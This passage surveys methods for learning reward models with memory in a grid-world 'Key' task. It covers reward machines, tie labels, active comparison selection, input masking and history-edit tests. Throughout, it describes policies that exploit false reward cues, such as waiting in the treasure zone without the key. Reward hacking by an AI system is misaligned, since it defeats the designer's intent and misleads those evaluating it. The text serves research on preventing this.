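A reward model for the Key task needs to remember only whether the agent has visited the key zone. A full history contains that fact, but also the step count, the starting area and every other place the agent has been. A designer can avoid these extra cues by limiting what the memory holds or by training the model so that a particular cue becomes useless. But every such method can also remove something the task needs.

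### Limiting what the memory can hold

A reward machine has a finite set of states, rules for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward for each move. In an example from *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), an agent delivers coffee in an office grid world, and each state of the reward machine represents a different degree of task completion.

The ten-step version of Key needs only two states, "no key" and "has key", and the state switches permanently from the first to the second when the agent enters the key zone.

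A two-state machine can't count to step 5. Suppose the agent stays in the treasure zone for all ten steps, so the machine receives the same input every time. The machine can only stay in its first state, switch once and stay, or switch at every step, so after the first step its rewards are either constant or alternating. "Treasure after step 5" requires five zeros followed by five ones, which takes at least six states.

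The labels also have far fewer rewards to determine. The machine has one reward for each of the six combinations of two states and three places, and 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of rules for changing state. A table with a separate reward for every history has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 entries for the tenth step alone.

But a two-state machine can still record the wrong event. Suppose it switches when the agent is outside both zones, and rewards the treasure zone from then on. In trajectory 1 of the earlier table, the agent crosses the space between the zones on its way to the treasure, so the machine predicts a return of 5. In trajectories 2 to 4, the agent never enters the treasure zone after being outside both zones, so the machine predicts 0 for each. The correct machine makes the same four predictions.

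A policy trained on the false machine will start just outside the treasure zone and spend the other nine steps inside, for a predicted return of 9 and a true return of 0. Fetching the key first gives a predicted return of at most 6. Under the rule "treasure after step 5", both strategies have a predicted return of at most 5. The smaller memory rules out this time-based rule but still allows a false rule that gives the policy a stronger incentive to skip the key.

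Limiting the size of a recurrent network's memory is less reliable, because one continuous number can take many values. The two-number memory that Early and colleagues used still stored the step count in Timer and the starting area in Key. A limit that is too tight causes misspecification. The robot that has to press a button eight times needs a machine with nine states, one for each number of presses from zero to eight.

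If the designer doesn't know how many states a task needs, an algorithm can search for the smallest number that works. Hyde and Santos's algorithm starts with two states and adds another only if no two-state machine resolves every reward conflict. In the Key example, the correct machine and the false one both have two states, so preferring small machines wouldn't tell them apart.

Hyde and Santos point out that most earlier methods assume a list of events that the machine can respond to. If the only event on the list is entering the key zone, the clock and the walk between zones cannot change the machine's state. But if the designer leaves out an event that matters, the reward model is misspecified again. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) learn the machine without this list or the step-by-step rewards that Hyde and Santos's algorithm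 needs. They use trajectories and information about the policy, and an active version of the method requests extensions of particular trajectories to reduce the data needed. They tested the method only on grid worlds. *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (2024) cites a 2023 paper by Hsiung and colleagues on learning reward machines through preference queries.

### Comparisons that contradict a suspected cue

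A designer who suspects a cue can collect pairs of trajectories that contradict it. Trajectories 1 and 5 are such a pair, because the agent makes the same late visit to the treasure in both but has the key only in trajectory 1.

Pairs that people judge equal are also useful. Trajectory 5 visits the treasure late and trajectory 4 does not, but both are worth 0 because the agent never has the key. The model that rewards late treasure predicts that trajectory 5 will be preferred with probability 0.993. Its loss on this tie is 2.51, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives both trajectories the same return.

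*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) automatically generates pairs of answers to train reward models for language models. It changes one attribute that should affect an answer's quality and labels the better version as preferred. It also matches two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, so that the model learns not to reward features such as bullet points when the content is irrelevant. The paper warns that changing one attribute can unintentionally change others.

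This problem is harder to avoid with history because every event takes time. An agent that fetches the key reaches the treasure later than one that goes straight there, so the designer has to delay the agent that doesn't fetch the key. Automatic tie labels are also risky if the suspected false cue actually matters. In Timer, labelling an early and a late treasure visit as equal would teach the model to ignore timing, which determines the reward.

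People can also state which difference matters. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* trains a reward model so that the part of its representation that matches the stated reason accounts for the preference. In a test where a robot must pick up the larger of two cubes, a standard model trained on two tasks ranked 60% of pairs correctly after the researchers swapped the colours. The better version trained with reasons ranked 82% correctly, and 78% when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. A program wrote the reasons, so people's explanations may work less well. The model also adds up features of single steps, so a reason such as "it had the key" would help only if the designer gave the model a memory.

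### Active selection of comparisons

When designers don't know which cue to suspect, they can choose the comparisons that should most reduce the reward model's uncertainty. Chen and colleagues, who designed the tasks with the rippling glass of water, tested this in 2024 on six grid-world tasks. Calm water was the false cue in three of them. In the other three, the target usually had the same location or colour during training, but not in testing.

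The researchers recorded behaviour from a nearly random policy, a partly trained one and an expert. They limited low-scoring runs to 10% of the data to imitate real settings where failures are costly. Their reward model was a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights. Their method picks the run whose place in a ranking should reveal most about those weights, then asks for comparisons with runs already in the ranking until it finds the new run's place. It also derives labels from the ranking, so if run A beats B and B beats C, nobody has to compare A with C.

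Each method could use up to 300 comparisons, or 600 on the goal-position and door tasks. A new policy then trained on the learned reward. The table gives its average true return over five runs and the p-value for the ranking method's improvement over standard training.

| Task | False cue | Standard | Information gain on separate pairs | Ranking method | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Calm water | 12.9 | 7.3 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
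| Moving obstacles | Calm water | 7.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava, changing goal | Goal's usual position | 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | Key's usual colour | 10.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | Door's usual wall | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

The ranking method did better on all six tasks, but the evidence is strong on only one. In a further test with 25 runs per version, 2 policies failed with the ranking method and 6 with standard training. Choosing separate pairs by information gain also led to 6 failures, so active selection alone didn't help in that test. Standard training became as consistent as the ranking method with 1,500 comparisons, five times as many as the ranking method used.

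Selecting from recorded runs can't supply behaviour they lack, such as a late treasure visit without the key. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, therefore generate new trajectories by sampling several reward functions that are plausible given the labels so far and producing the behaviour that would follow if each were the true one. In Key, "treasure after step 5" could produce an agent that waits in the treasure zone, and the correct rule would produce one that fetches the key. Comparing these two agents would expose the false cue.

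The method also varies the environment. *CRED* (2026), a later paper on the method, selects a new environment before generating each pair. The method learns weights on features of a trajectory, so it can only separate cues that those features capture. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) directs comparisons towards features whose importance is still unspecified. If a designer wrongly treats the importance of elapsed time as already specified, this approach would be unlikely to vary it.

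Policy training can also produce the missing behaviour. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on a hand-written reward. They then collect comparisons between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, use them to learn a correction to the reward, and repeat the cycle. When the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, training favours lowering the worse trajectory's reward over raising the better one's.

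The method matched or outperformed the alternatives on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, with far fewer comparisons. In Key, it would compare the waiting agent with a reference agent that fetches the key. But the correction depends on only one transition, so the designer would have to give the correction a memory too.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant inputs

Another approach is to keep an input but penalise the reward model for responding to it. Yang and colleagues apply this to the length and style of language models' responses. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to decide which inputs are irrelevant.

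In their tests, a robot arm delivers a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The reward model learns from demonstrations, each with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model reads the instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers in the state as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). Training then adds noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

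$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s \in \tau} \sum_{j=1}^{19} (1 - m_j)\,\big|\,r(\tilde{s}^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big|\right]$$

Here τ is the demonstration, ℓ is the instruction, and s̃⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with noise added to its jth number.

A simpler method sets the irrelevant numbers to zero, but the model then loses any number the mask removes by mistake. With the penalty, the model can still use that number if it fits the demonstrations much better by doing so. The penalty worked with both perfect masks and the language model's masks, but zeroing worked poorly with the language model's masks and well with perfect ones. A reward model that received the instruction but no mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

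With clear instructions, the language model kept every relevant number, but about 21% of the numbers it kept were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", it missed about 9% of the relevant numbers, and 47% of the numbers it kept were irrelevant. When a language model first used the demonstrations to clarify the vague instructions, the share of kept numbers that were irrelevant fell to about 30%, but the share of relevant numbers missed rose slightly, to about 12%.

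The same penalty could apply to a step counter that the reward model receives as a separate input. The designer would change only the counter and penalise any resulting change in the reward. But a recurrent model may still track elapsed time, because it can count the steps it reads.

Masking a recurrent memory is harder because its numbers have no fixed meaning. One number may reflect both whether the agent has the key and how much time has passed, so adding noise to it would disturb both. The designer could instead edit the history, for example by adding idle steps before the agent fetches the key, and penalise the reward model if its later rewards change. Shuffling the frames in robot progress models has a similar purpose.

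Relevance also depends on what happened in the episode. In Key, the agent's position at step 3 matters only if the agent was in the key zone, so a fixed mask on that position would be wrong in some episodes. The mask would have to refer to events instead. Hwang and colleagues' reward adds up scores for single states, so their results don't show whether a language model can judge which past events matter.

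### Testing a model for history cues

High accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't rule out a false cue if they come from the same source as the training data, because they contain the same correlation. In the cube-picking test, a standard model trained on that task alone ranked 98% of new pairs correctly, but only 54% after the colours were swapped. In a camera-image version of the test, its accuracy on pulling the larger cube fell from 100% to 5%. Increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 improved a standard model only marginally.

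A more informative test is to edit the history and check whether the score changes as it should. The table shows how three edits to trajectory 1 affect the returns predicted by the correct rule and two false rules.

| Edit to trajectory 1 | Treasure after key | Treasure after step 5 | Treasure after being outside both zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Set the step counter back by five | 5 | 0 | 5 |
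| Replace the key visit with steps outside both zones | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Move the key visit to the end | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Shifting the clock exposes the rule that depends on time, but not the one that records the wrong event. Deleting or moving the key visit exposes both. The designer has to work out in advance how a correct model would respond to each change. In Timer, for example, the score should change when the clock does.

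Designers can also build whole trajectories by hand. Early and colleagues did this for the Charger task, with probes in which the agent charged for the best length of time, stayed after reaching full charge, or moved in and out of the charging zone. The learned memory tracked the charge as intended, but as in Key, the researchers examined only their most accurate model.

Errors in a reward model's output don't always lead to a bad policy. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score display from Seaquest, the reward model's output became much noisier, but a policy trained on it still performed fairly well. A designer therefore has to train a policy to find out whether an error matters.

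The policy used to test a reward model should be a new one, not the one that trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze learned rewards, trained new policies on them from scratch and measured the new policies' true return. On HalfCheetah, they varied how long the original policy trained while the reward model was learning. Longer training improved the original policy but led to worse new policies. The researchers suggest that with longer training, the comparisons used to train the reward model came mostly from good behaviour, so it gave poor guidance to an untrained policy.

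The same could happen in Key, where a policy that learned early to fetch the key might never try waiting in the treasure zone, while a new policy might find that exploit first. Outside simulation, nobody can calculate the true return, so people would have to judge the new policy's behaviour.

One successful retraining run isn't enough to show that a reward model is reliable. In a two-room grid world, McKinney and colleagues found that some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. Averaging the outputs of five reward models prevented these failures. None of their reward models had a memory. To test a reward model with memory, the designer should let some of the new policies see that memory, because a policy that can't see it may fail to find an exploit.
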